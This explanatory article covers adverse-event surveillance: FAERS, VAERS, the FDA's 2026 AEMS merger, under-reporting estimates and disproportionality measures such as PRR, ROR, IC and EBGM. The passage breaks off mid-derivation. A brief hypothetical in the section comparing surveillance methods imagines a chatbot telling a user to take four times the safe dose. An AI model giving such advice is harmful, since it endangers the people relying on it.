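# Detecting harm by spontaneous reports and by active surveillance: FAERS, VAERS and the monitoring of AI systems

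## How harms are found after a product is in use

Post-market surveillance is the search for harms that a product causes once ordinary people are using it. It exists because tests before approval cannot find every harm, and it has been used longest for medicines and vaccines. In the United States, much of this work has relied on the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which covers drugs and biologics (medicines that come from living cells), and the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which covers vaccines. Both depend on spontaneous reporting, also called passive surveillance, in which a patient, a clinician or a company notices a possible harm and reports it. In active surveillance, analysts choose a population or a body of records and search it for harms. When they search with a statistical or machine-learned model, the method is called model-based surveillance. Companies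 and governments are now building both passive and active surveillance for AI systems, some of whose harms also appear only in use.

Suppose that 200,000 people take a hay-fever tablet for the first time on a Monday, and one of them has a headache that evening. The headache is an adverse event because it followed the tablet, whether or not anyone thinks the tablet caused it. It becomes an adverse reaction when someone judges or suspects that the tablet caused it. Over the next few days, sixty users ring the manufacturer about headaches they had that Monday, and many describe the same unusual throbbing behind one eye. This pattern is a signal, which is information that suggests a possible new link and is strong enough to investigate, but is not proof.

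To turn cases into a rate, the manufacturer needs the denominator, here the 200,000 people who took the tablet. It also needs the background rate, which is how often similar people who did not take the tablet have headaches. If one in ten such adults has a headache on any given day, about 20,000 of the users would have had one that Monday even if the tablet had no effect. The sixty calls alone therefore don't show whether the tablet is harmful.

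### Why trials miss harms

A drug trial includes far fewer people than will later take the drug, so it can miss rare harms. If each of n people in a trial has the same probability p of some serious harm, the chance that none of them suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, after a trial with no cases. This rate is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases is therefore consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, a thousand of them could suffer a harm that the trial never recorded. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 people without a case.

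Even this overstates what trials can detect, because it assumes that the harm never happens without the drug and that investigators recognise it when it happens. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would have a stroke during the trial without the drug, and the drug doubles that risk. The expected number of strokes among 3,000 people then rises from three to six. If the drug had no effect on strokes, six or more would still occur in about one trial in twelve. Investigators who check a dozen unrelated harms of that frequency should expect about one such excess even if the drug causes none of them.

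Trials can also miss harms that take a long time to appear. For medicines that people will take for years, a guideline agreed by regulators and drug companies through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) recommends testing the drug in about 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 taking it for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 people develops a harm that takes a year to appear, its true rate could still be 3 in 100. Some harms take much longer. American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women for about three decades before physicians in Boston linked it, in 1971, to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, by then in their teens and early twenties.

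Other harms depend on who takes the drug and what else they take. Trials often exclude pregnant women, frail older people and patients on several other medicines. The antihistamine terfenadine was safe for most people who took it alone, but it could build up in the blood and cause a fatal heart rhythm when taken with the antifungal ketoconazole or the antibiotic erythromycin, which slow its breakdown in the liver. A larger trial of healthy hay-fever sufferers would not have found this interaction.

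The thalidomide disaster led governments to collect reports nationally. The West German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Roughly 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, many with shortened or missing limbs. In 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked the defects to the drug. Neither man had a national office that was already collecting similar cases from other doctors. Britain opened one in 1964, with the Yellow Card Scheme, and the World Health Organization began to pool countries' reports in 1968. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had never approved thalidomide, but in 1962 Congress passed a law that strengthened drug testing and manufacturers' duty to report adverse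 reactions.

The limb defects were normally so rare that a few cases in one clinic could alarm an attentive doctor. Spontaneous reporting still works best for harms like these, which are striking and hard to explain any other way. If a drug had caused a modest rise in miscarriages, which are common anyway, doctors in the same clinics might not have suspected it.

### FAERS and VAERS

The FDA built FAERS to support its surveillance of drugs and biologics already on the market. According to the FDA, the database holds reports of adverse events, medication errors, and complaints about quality problems that led to adverse events. Manufacturers must report an event that is both serious and absent from the product's label within 15 calendar days of learning of it, and they include most other events in periodic reports. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily, either to the FDA through its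 MedWatch programme or to the manufacturer, which must then report the event to the FDA under the same rules.

A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an event. Better reports add the dose, the dates, the patient's age and history, other medicines, the outcome and a written account of what happened. The file format follows an ICH standard, E2B, so that companies and regulators in different countries can exchange reports. Coders translate each event into a standard vocabulary, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), so staff can count different wordings of one complaint together.

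VAERS dates from 1990, and the FDA runs it jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The legal duty to report is broader for vaccines than for drugs. Under a 1986 law, health-care providers must report certain events, listed in an official table, that occur within a set time after a particular vaccine, such as a severe allergic reaction within seven days. They must also report any event that the manufacturer lists as a reason to withhold further doses. Manufacturers must report the adverse events they learn of, and anyone else, including a parent, may report. The form has fields for the vaccine, its maker, the lot number, the dates of vaccination and first symptoms, the outcome, and the patient's medical history. Investigators can use the lot number to look for a bad batch and the dates to see whether symptoms cluster at a particular interval after the dose.

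Reports required by law can still be late. According to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026), 55 per cent of summary reports on medical devices, which have their own database, missed the FDA's 30-day deadline.

The FDA warns that an event reported to FAERS may have been caused by the patient's underlying disease, another drug or something else. A report reflects only the reporter's observations and opinions, and its details may not have been confirmed. Some reports are incomplete, and others are duplicates. The FDA also says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs. Similar warnings apply to VAERS, which accepts reports whether or not a link with the vaccine is plausible.

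Several people can report the same patient's case, and the FDA's databases don't all handle the resulting duplicates the same way. If staff who run the food database notice that a consumer and the consumer's doctor have both reported a case, they delete one of the reports, according to FDA's *Human Foods Complaint System (HFCS)*. In the device files, by contrast, one event can produce four records, from the hospital, the distributor, the manufacturer and someone reporting voluntarily, according to FDA's *MDR Data Files*.

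Report counts lack a denominator, the total use of the product, and this is a deeper problem than the duplicates. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, an opinion article in The Scientist, points out that without this figure nobody can compare the safety of two products from these counts. Suppose one drug has 500 reports and a rival has 50, but the first has twenty times as many users. Its users then file reports at half the rival's rate. Even this compares only reporting rates, and most harms are never reported.

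A report is the start of an inquiry. A 2007 law requires the FDA to screen the FAERS database regularly and publish a quarterly list of potential signals. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks Identified* states that a drug's place on the list means the agency is evaluating a potential signal, not that it has found the drug to cause the harm. If the evaluation confirms the signal, the FDA may change the label, require a programme to manage the risk or gather more data.

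### The merger of the databases in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace its separate databases. The FDA said at the launch that it had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, at a cost of about $37 million a year. The merger began with FAERS, VAERS data and two databases for animal drugs and animal foods. The agency also switched from quarterly to real-time publication, and it expects to save about $120 million over five years.

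VAERS remains in operation, and the ways of reporting, compulsory and voluntary, have not changed, according to the law-firm newsletter *FDA in Flux* (Mondaq, 2026). The FDA's release listed VAERS among the systems that AEMS would replace, and CIDRAP repeated this in the headline *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. But the release also notes that AEMS will display VAERS data and that the CDC co-manages VAERS. *FDA in Flux* found the new dashboard almost identical to the old FAERS one, apart from tabs for drugs and biologics, cosmetics and vaccines. It found no animal data there, although the FDA had announced some.

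The FDA promised to add reports on all the products it regulates to AEMS by the end of May. FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements*, a notice to companies that file device reports electronically, scheduled test deployments for 11 May and 8 June and the live deployment for 27 July, eight weeks after the deadline. In late July the FDA still said that device data would arrive in AEMS later in 2026, and it was still running the old search page, which FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* describes as updated monthly. This is a large gap, since devices account for more than two million reports a year, about a third of the total. The food database was also still separate at the end of May, with its own files to download. It is unclear whether tobacco reports met the deadline, or whether the July deployment put device reports on the public dashboard.

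Real-time publication lets outside researchers immediately see a cluster of reports that might have waited up to three months for the next quarterly release. Mondaq objects that reports published before anyone reviews them may distort signals, and that patients may give up a useful medicine because of deaths it did not cause. The dashboard shows a disclaimer whenever a user opens a product tab, but The Scientist considers this inadequate because the FDA invited no formal public comment before the launch and the dashboard has no tool for testing whether a drug–event pair appears more often than the rest of the database would predict. The criticism goes a little far in one respect, since the FDA's introduction to the dashboard also warns against calculating rates from reports. Still, neither that warning nor faster publication supplies the number of users needed to calculate a rate. AEMS changes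 how soon and where people can see reports, but not what the reports contain.

### What each kind of surveillance observes

Two other methods use records that people create for ordinary purposes. Health-record surveillance searches insurance claims and medical records, as the FDA does through its Sentinel System and the CDC through the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Input–output monitoring uses models to examine an AI system's inputs and outputs.

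| Kind of surveillance | What it observes | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reporting | Harms that somebody noticed, suspected and reported | A denominator, a background rate and every harm that nobody reported |
| Health-record surveillance | Exposures and diagnosed outcomes in a known population | Harms that never led to a diagnosis, and products bought without a record |
| Input–output monitoring | The behaviour of an AI system, request by request | What happened to people afterwards |

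Suppose a hay-fever tablet disturbs the heartbeat of some users. A spontaneous report requires a patient or doctor to suspect the tablet, which is unlikely if the patient is seventy and already has a weak heart. An analyst with insurance claims can look for the harm even if no patient or doctor suspected it. She can count the people who collected a prescription, count how many of them went to hospital with an abnormal rhythm in the following month, and compare them with similar people who had no prescription. But she won't learn that a user felt faint if that user stopped taking the tablets and never saw a doctor. If the tablet is sold without a prescription, she may not know who took it.

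Suppose that a chatbot tells a user to take four times the safe dose. The developer's log holds the question and the answer, and a model that scans the log may flag the exchange within seconds, even if the user notices nothing wrong. The log also gives the number of conversations, which can serve as a rough denominator, though one person may account for hundreds of them. The log usually ends when the user closes the window, so the developer can see that the advice was dangerous but not whether anyone followed it. A hospital may treat the overdose and record it correctly without mentioning a chatbot. Someone who knows about both the conversation and the overdose, perhaps the patient or a relative who finds the conversation later, would have to report the connection to the developer or to one of the public databases of AI incidents.

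## Why most harms are never reported

Suppose a blood-pressure tablet gives a woman a dry cough. Her case is useful in FAERS only if she or her doctor notices the cough and attributes it to the tablet, even though a cold or a dusty office could explain it just as well. One of them then has to file a report with enough detail for an analyst to use.

The share of harms that get through every step is the sensitivity of spontaneous reporting. It is a product of four probabilities, each of which applies only to the cases that survived the step before:

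sensitivity = P(noticed) × P(attributed) × P(reported) × P(usable)

As an invented example, suppose people notice half of all harms, attribute 30 per cent of those to the product and report 30 per cent of the ones they attribute. Then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, so 4.5 per cent of harms would reach the database. If one report in ten is too thin to use, about 4 per cent would remain. Reminding doctors to report would have a limited effect. Even if doctors and patients reported every harm they suspected, only 15 per cent would reach the database, because people either missed the rest or did not attribute them to the product.

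Harms that look like ordinary illness usually go unreported because nobody attributes them to the drug. Suppose a drug makes an illness R times as common among its users as among similar people who don't take it, by adding new cases to those that would have happened anyway. The chance that the drug caused any one user's illness is then (R − 1)/R. If R is 20, as it might be for a rare blistering rash, the chance is 95 per cent, and a doctor has good reason to suspect the drug. If the drug raises the number of heart attacks by a quarter, R is 1.25 and the chance is only 20 per cent. A doctor who attributes every user's heart attack to age and smoking will be right four times out of five, and will never file a report. This is partly why doctors could overlook the heart attacks that the painkiller rofecoxib caused.

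Headache after smallpox vaccination is an example of an ordinary symptom that few people report. *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States* reports that VAERS received 95 reports of headache among 665,000 vaccinated people, or about one in 7,000. Researchers who actively followed 526 vaccinated military personnel also found 95 headaches, or nearly one in five, though many of the 526 would have had a headache without the vaccine. The reporting rate also varied within VAERS. Another analysis found at least 110 headaches among 38,885 civilians, about twenty times the rate in the larger group.

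### Measuring what is missing

To estimate under-reporting, researchers need a count of the harm that does not depend on reports. Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, divided the number of reported events by the number of doses given or distributed, and then divided the result by the rate of the same event in controlled studies. If the studies find 10 cases per million doses and the reporting system receives 2 per million, its sensitivity is 20 per cent. The answer is only as good as the independent count, which can miss cases too. (Where two incomplete lists overlap, statisticians can estimate how many cases are on neither, a method called capture–recapture.)

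For drugs, the usual figure is that 94 per cent of adverse reactions go unreported. It comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), which gathered 37 studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers had searched intensively for reactions, and Hazell and Shakir calculated what share had never reached the local, regional or national reporting system. The median was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the results ran from 82 to 98 per cent. The share reported therefore ranged from 2 to 18 per cent, a ninefold difference, even with the highest and lowest quarters of the results left out.

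Serious reactions were somewhat more likely to be reported, but not in every setting. In the general-practice studies that allowed a comparison, median under-reporting was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In hospital studies it remained at 95 per cent even for serious reactions. Among 19 studies that each looked for a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85 per cent.

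Even a harm that should be easy to notice and attribute to a drug can go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of the patient's skin die and peel away, and a drug is usually the cause. A Canadian study counted 674 cases over six years, of which only 4 per cent, about 27, had reached the national reporting programme, according to Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Doctors probably recognised most of the unreported cases but didn't file a report. Practice varies a good deal, however. At one Australian centre, staff had filed reports for 72 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

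VAERS has done much better for some severe harms after vaccination. Earlier studies found that it had received reports of 47 per cent of the cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after rotavirus vaccine, and 68 per cent of the cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine. Miller and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, made the same kind of estimate for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. They divided the reporting rate in VAERS by the rate in the health records of the Vaccine Safety Datalink.

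| Vaccine | Share of anaphylaxis cases in VAERS | Share of Guillain-Barré cases in VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | 13% | 12% (2012–13 vaccine) |
| Pneumococcal polysaccharide | 13–27% | no estimate |
| Chickenpox | 21% | no estimate |
| Shingles (live vaccine) | 24% | no estimate |
| Human papillomavirus (four-strain) | 24% | 64% |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 25% | no estimate |
| Pandemic influenza, 2009 | 76% | 15–55% |

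VAERS received reports of 13 per cent of anaphylaxis cases after the seasonal flu vaccine and 76 per cent after the pandemic one, although anaphylaxis is equally easy to recognise after either. The most likely explanation is that the pandemic vaccine was new and both doctors and the public were watching it closely. The figures are rough, because VAERS covers the whole country while the Datalink covers the members of certain health plans, and because anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome are so rare after vaccination that a few cases can shift a percentage. The estimate for Guillain-Barré syndrome after the pandemic vaccine is 15 or 55 per cent, depending on which Datalink study is used for comparison.

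Estimates for FAERS vary even more. Alatawi and colleagues divided the number of reports of a drug's known side effect by an estimate of how many people used the drug, then compared the result with the rate expected from labels and published studies. For statins, which lower cholesterol, FAERS contained roughly 0.01 to 44 per cent of the expected events, depending on the event. For drugs whose effective dose is close to their toxic dose, the range was 20 per cent to more than 100. A figure above 100 per cent means that either the reports included duplicates and events that the drug had not caused, or the expected number was too low.

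The lowest estimates of reporting are for eye drops. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) studied a glaucoma treatment and artificial tears made by their employer, a Mexican company. The company had sold about 195 million daily doses of the glaucoma drops in Latin America over five and a half years and received 75 spontaneous reports of adverse reactions. It also telephoned 246 patients in Peru three times over 60 days, and they described 94 reactions. Per dose, the company received about one spontaneous report for every 16,600 reactions described in the calls, or 0.006 per cent. For the artificial tears, it received one for every 28,000.

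These ratios are unreliable because they assume that patients used every dose sold and count only the reports that reached the company. Peru is not among the countries from which the company counted reports on the glaucoma drops. The reactions recorded in the two sets of glaucoma data are more informative than the ratio. All 94 reactions from the telephone calls were mild, and 76 of them were eye irritation, which the product information already listed. The 75 spontaneous reports included 16 moderate reactions and 2 severe ones, and they covered 36 kinds of reaction, compared with 11 from the calls. Spontaneous reporting missed almost all of the eye irritation, but it drew on far more patients than anyone could telephone and found the only severe reactions.

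### The "fewer than 1 per cent" claim

Critics of vaccines often say that fewer than 1 per cent of vaccine adverse events reach VAERS. The figure comes from Lazarus and Klompas (2010), *Electronic Support for Public Health–Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (ESP:VAERS)*, the final report on a grant from a US government health agency. The report gives no citation or calculation for it. The preceding statement is that less than 0.3 per cent of all adverse drug events, and 1 to 13 per cent of serious ones, reach the FDA, and only the word "likewise" connects the vaccine figure to it. Vaxopedia (2019), a pro-vaccine reference site, traces the original claims about VAERS under-reporting to an old study of drug reactions that did not concern vaccines.

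Lazarus and Klompas used software to search the records of a large medical practice around Boston for diagnoses, test results and prescriptions that might point to a reaction in the 30 days after each vaccination. Between June 2006 and October 2009 the practice gave 1.4 million doses to 376,452 people, and the software flagged 35,570 possible reactions, or 2.6 per cent of vaccinations. The team had planned to compare its findings with VAERS, but its contacts at the CDC left and the agency's consultants stopped answering, so the study could not measure what share of events people report. The vaccine did not necessarily cause the flagged events, since some people fall ill in any given month.

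A later trial of the software suggests that doctors would have dismissed most of the flags. *Harnessing Electronic Health Records to Enhance Reporting* (Yih, Klompas and colleagues, 2019) describes eight months at a health system in Ohio. Staff gave 91,622 vaccinations, and the software sent clinicians 1,385 messages about possible reactions. Clinicians answered 209 of the messages and confirmed 16 for VAERS. The software sent another 16 to VAERS without waiting for an answer because it rated them highly probable. Yih and colleagues also cite a CDC estimate that VAERS receives reports of fewer than 5 per cent of certain severe events, such as a dangerous fall in platelets after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. This is well below the rate Miller and colleagues found for anaphylaxis, which again suggests that the reporting rate depends on the event.

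Even if a reporting rate of 1 per cent were right for adverse events of every kind, most of those events would be minor ones such as fevers and sore arms. *Adverse Events Following Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccination and the Case of Seizures* followed 2,149 children in southern Italy after a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine and recorded 992 adverse events, of which 828 were fevers. Few parents would report a day's fever to a national database. Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the US health secretary, cited the 1 per cent figure in February 2025 when he argued that the existing monitoring does not work. One of the researchers behind the figure has explained that most reactions are too mild to be worth reporting, according to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *RFK Jr. disparages existing vaccine safety monitoring systems*.

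The figure does the most harm when people use it to multiply report counts. In May 2026 Senator Ron Johnson claimed that COVID-19 vaccines may have killed 3.9 million people, a number that IBTimes UK's *Fact Check* (2026) attributes to faulty arithmetic, a misapplied study and a misreading of VAERS. The claim appears to treat the deaths in VAERS as a small fraction of the true total. But people are far more likely to report a death than a sore arm, and a death that follows a vaccination may be a coincidence, so multiplying the reported deaths also multiplies those the vaccine didn't cause.

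No single multiplier can correct the counts for under-reporting. A hundred reports of anaphylaxis would represent about 130 cases at the sensitivity that Miller and colleagues found for the pandemic flu vaccine, but about 770 at their figure for the seasonal vaccine. For mild irritation from eye drops, the multiplier might run into the thousands. An FDA study described in the National Academies' *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997) found that reporting rates also varied substantially from one state to another. Because some harms are more likely to be reported than others, under-reporting distorts both comparisons between products and the statistics that analysts use to find signals.

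### Why people don't report, and what changes it

In 1976 William Inman, a British drug-safety physician, listed reasons why doctors fail to report adverse reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used an expanded version of the list to sort the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries. Ignorance, which included not recognising a reaction and not knowing what to report or where, appeared in 86 per cent of the studies. Lethargy, which covered lack of time and lack of interest, appeared in 85 per cent. Just under half mentioned complacency, the belief that any drug on the market must be well tolerated, and a similar share mentioned fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion.

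Those are percentages of studies, not of respondents. On average, 38 per cent of respondents cited ignorance and 33 per cent cited lethargy. The answers are self-reported, and none of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond, who may well be the least interested in reporting.

The physicians in a survey that Aung and colleagues cite gave more practical reasons for not reporting a reaction: it was already well known (76 per cent), it was trivial (71 per cent) or they were unsure of the cause (66 per cent). The first two are partly defensible, since another report of a familiar rash adds little to a system meant to find unknown harms. Doubt about the cause is a worse reason, because regulators ask for reports of suspected reactions, and a doctor who waits for proof will withhold early cases that could have alerted them to a new harm.

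Less is known about why patients do not report. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues found only 13 studies for *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (2023). In ten of them, patients did not know they could report, did not see why it mattered or did not recognise the reaction. Others thought reporting was the doctor's job, or did not report because the reaction had passed. In all three studies that found a link with education, better-educated people were more likely to report. A harm that falls mainly on people with little schooling may therefore produce fewer reports than an equally common harm among graduates.

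Training can raise reporting, at least for a while. *Interventions to improve spontaneous adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals* (Paudyal, Al-hamid and colleagues, 2020) pooled five randomised trials of education and found that trained professionals filed about 3.5 times as many reports as the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 7.1). Reports of unexpected reactions, which matter more than the total, rose about fivefold. Face-to-face contact seems to be important. In a Portuguese trial, workshops for physicians quadrupled reporting over 20 months, while telephone interviews made no significant difference. Emails and letters, each tested in a Swedish trial, did not significantly increase the number of reports.

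The gains tend to fade, however, and García-Abeijon and colleagues conclude that training has to be repeated. If a system catches 6 per cent of reactions, as the median in Hazell and Shakir's review implies, then 3.5 times as many reports would raise that to only about 21 per cent, leaving almost four in five unreported.

Incentives have been followed by larger increases in reporting, but the evidence is weaker. A Chinese hospital study that combined rewards with penalties recorded an increase of 855 per cent. Reports rose by 379 per cent in Saudi Arabia after incentives that included extra leave and an employee-of-the-month award, and by 59 per cent in a study that offered lottery tickets. All seven randomised trials in the review by Paudyal and colleagues tested education, so none of these results comes from a randomised comparison. Half of the review's 28 studies had no control group.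 A hospital that starts to reward reporting may well change other things in the same year. It may also get more reports of trivial reactions, since those are the easiest to find.

Easier forms help mostly when they reach the doctor at the right moment. In the Ohio trial, the software filled in much of the report from the patient's record and asked the clinician to confirm it. The odds of a VAERS report rose thirtyfold, but clinicians still left 85 per cent of the messages unanswered. The Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann, interviewed in Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, argues that such tools fail when their designers ignore what motivates doctors, which is caring for the patient in front of them. He would improve how doctors document reactions in the medical record. That seems sound, because a doctor has her own reason to record that a patient reacted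 badly to penicillin, and a report to the regulator could then be a by-product.

### Duplicates, missing details and publicity

Report counts can also be too high, partly because of duplicates. Staff usually have no patient name, so they look for duplicates by comparing age, sex, dates, product and event. If they match too strictly, they count one case several times, but matching too loosely merges different people, such as two girls of the same age who fainted at the same school vaccination session. These errors matter most for rare harms, where three or four reports may be enough to start an investigation.

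Missing details make duplicates harder to spot and causes harder to judge. Analysts especially need the time between the first dose and the reaction, because without it they can't rule out that the reaction came first. This interval was missing from 17.5 per cent of 824 reports of serious reactions in Catalonia and impossible to determine in 15 per cent of more than 8,000 reports in a Japanese study, according to Aung and colleagues. A Brazilian study found that only 4.4 per cent of 999 reports were complete enough to assess the cause, whereas studies in some other countries rated nearly all reports as well documented. These results differ partly because each group of researchers set its own standard. Yih and colleagues note that VAERS reports often lack the lot number and the exact date of vaccination.

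The managers of VAERS chose to keep incomplete reports so as to capture as many reports as possible. This is probably right for an early-warning system, since rejecting such reports would lose cases, and even a poor report can prompt someone to call the doctor.

Stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity, novelty or legal action rather than by a rise in harm, is harder to deal with. Suppose that a drug injures 1,000 people every year and doctors report 5 per cent of the cases. After a television programme about the drug, they report 20 per cent. The count rises from 50 to 200, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. The additional reports may all be accurate and may be useful to an investigator, but they can't show that harm is increasing or that the drug is worse than a rival that got no publicity. Reports of bleeding after the launch of dabigatran, a blood thinner,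 raised this problem.

Regulators cause some of the effect. Australia's, for example, asks health professionals to report every suspected reaction to a new product but is more selective about older ones, so a new drug will tend to have more reports than an equally safe old one. Lawyers can have a stronger influence. According to Akarinohon's *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System*, a 2006 article in *Pediatrics* found that most VAERS reports about thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, were filed in connection with litigation, as were many of those about autism. The increase in these reports largely reflected lawsuits, so it was not good evidence that thimerosal causes autism.

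The US government may soon encourage reporting on a larger scale. In October 2026 Kennedy's department announced a programme on vaccine injuries that includes a proposal to pay physicians for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS and a requirement that electronic health records capture adverse events after vaccination, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. Payment could lead doctors to report real harms that they now leave out. It would also raise the count for every vaccine, even if none had become more dangerous, so analysts could not fairly compare the years before and after payments began.

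## Finding signals in reports without a denominator

Reports can show whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of what people report about a drug, even though they cannot show how often the drug causes it. Suppose 2 per cent of the reports about a new painkiller mention liver failure, compared with 0.2 per cent of the reports about all other drugs. An analyst can see that difference without knowing how many people took the painkiller. Specialists call it disproportionality and search for it across the huge number of drug–event pairs in databases such as FAERS.

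The other reports substitute for the missing background rate. They are a rough substitute because they come from people who took other drugs for other reasons and then decided to report something. This substitution causes many of the method's errors.

### Four measures of disproportionality

For each drug-event pair, the analyst sorts every report in the database into one of four groups. In an invented example, the database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern the drug.

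| | Reports of the event | Reports without the event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 220 | 99,780 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of the drug's reports divided by its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.02/0.00202 ≈ 9.9

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

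ROR = (a × d)/(b × c) = (20 × 98,800)/(980 × 200) ≈ 10.1

The PRR and ROR are nearly equal whenever the event makes up a small share of the reports, as it does here.

The information component (IC) compares the number of reports that mention both the drug and the event with the number expected if the two were unrelated. The event appears in 220 of the 100,000 reports, so about 2.2 of the 1,000 reports about the drug would be expected to mention it. In fact 20 do, which is 9.1 times the expected number. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so an IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many.

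Such ratios are erratic when there are few reports. If the expected number is 0.1, a single report is ten times as many as expected, but one misdiagnosis could have produced it. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a FAERS study of diabetes drugs, therefore uses a common version of the IC that adds 0.5 to both numbers:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5)/(expected + 0.5)] = log₂(20.5/2.7) ≈ 2.9

The addition lowers the ratio only from 9.1 to 7.6 for the pair with 20 reports, but from 10 to 2.5 for the pair with a single report. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls an estimate towards the value that would mean no association. The pull is strongest when there is little data.

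The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) is also a shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports, but the analyst uses the whole database to decide how much to shrink it. *Sources of Safety Data and Statistical Strategies for Design and Analysis* (Izem, Sanchez-Kam and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, which treats the number of reports for each pair as a random count whose average is the expected number multiplied by an unknown true ratio. The analyst first estimates how the true ratios are distributed across all pairs, using a mixture of two gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. She then updates this distribution with the reports for one pair, and the EBGM is the geometric mean of the updated distribution. If a pair has few reports, its EBGM ends up close to 1, and if it has many, its EBGM stays close to the raw ratio. An EBGM can't be calculated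 from the four numbers in the table alone, because the amount of shrinkage depends on all the other pairs.

Shrinkage matters because a large database contains many pairs with expected counts far below one. A few of these pairs will have two or three reports by chance, and without shrinkage they would fill the top of the ranking. *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS* looked for drugs reported alongside worsening cancer. Some of its highest RORs came from very few reports, so it focused on the most frequently reported drugs instead.

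Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome*, list the usual thresholds for a statistical signal:

| Measure | Usual threshold | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-squared of at least 4 | 9.9, with 20 reports and a chi-squared of about 146 |
| ROR | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1, with at least 3 reports | 10.1, with an interval of 6.3 to 16.0 |
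| IC | Lower end of the 95% interval (IC025) above 0 | 2.9, with a lower end of about 2.2 |
| EBGM | Fifth percentile (EB05 or EBGM05) above 2 | Needs the whole database |

Chi-squared measures how far the four counts depart from what chance would produce. The thresholds are conventions, and some researchers choose stricter ones. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, for instance, requires a PRR and an ROR of at least 3. It also warns against comparing the values of different measures, because an IC of 2.9 and a PRR of 9.9 can describe the same reports.

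No threshold removes false alarms when analysts test thousands of pairs. If 10,000 pairs had many reports and no real association, about 250 would cross the ROR threshold by chance, because the lower end of a 95 per cent interval lies above the true value 2.5 per cent of the time.

Agencies prefer different measures. According to Izem and colleagues, Britain's regulator has used the PRR, the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala has used the IC, and the FDA has used the EBGM. The FDA also ran empirical Bayes screening on VAERS reports about COVID-19 vaccines and shared the results with the CDC, according to a 2023 CDC email released by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

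### When under-reporting cancels out

Under-reporting does not always distort these ratios. Let N be the number of cases that occur for a pair and p the chance that someone reports each case, so that the database receives N × p reports. Now suppose that p is a drug factor, u, multiplied by an event factor, v. A new drug might have a high u because doctors are watching it, and a deadly event might have a high v because people rarely ignore it. With one drug and event of interest (numbered 1) and one other drug and event for comparison (numbered 2), and with the drug's number written first:

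ROR = (N₁₁u₁v₁ × N₂₂u₂v₂)/(N₁₂u₁v₂ × N₂₁u₂v₁) = (N₁₁ × N₂₂)/(N₁₂ × N₂₁)

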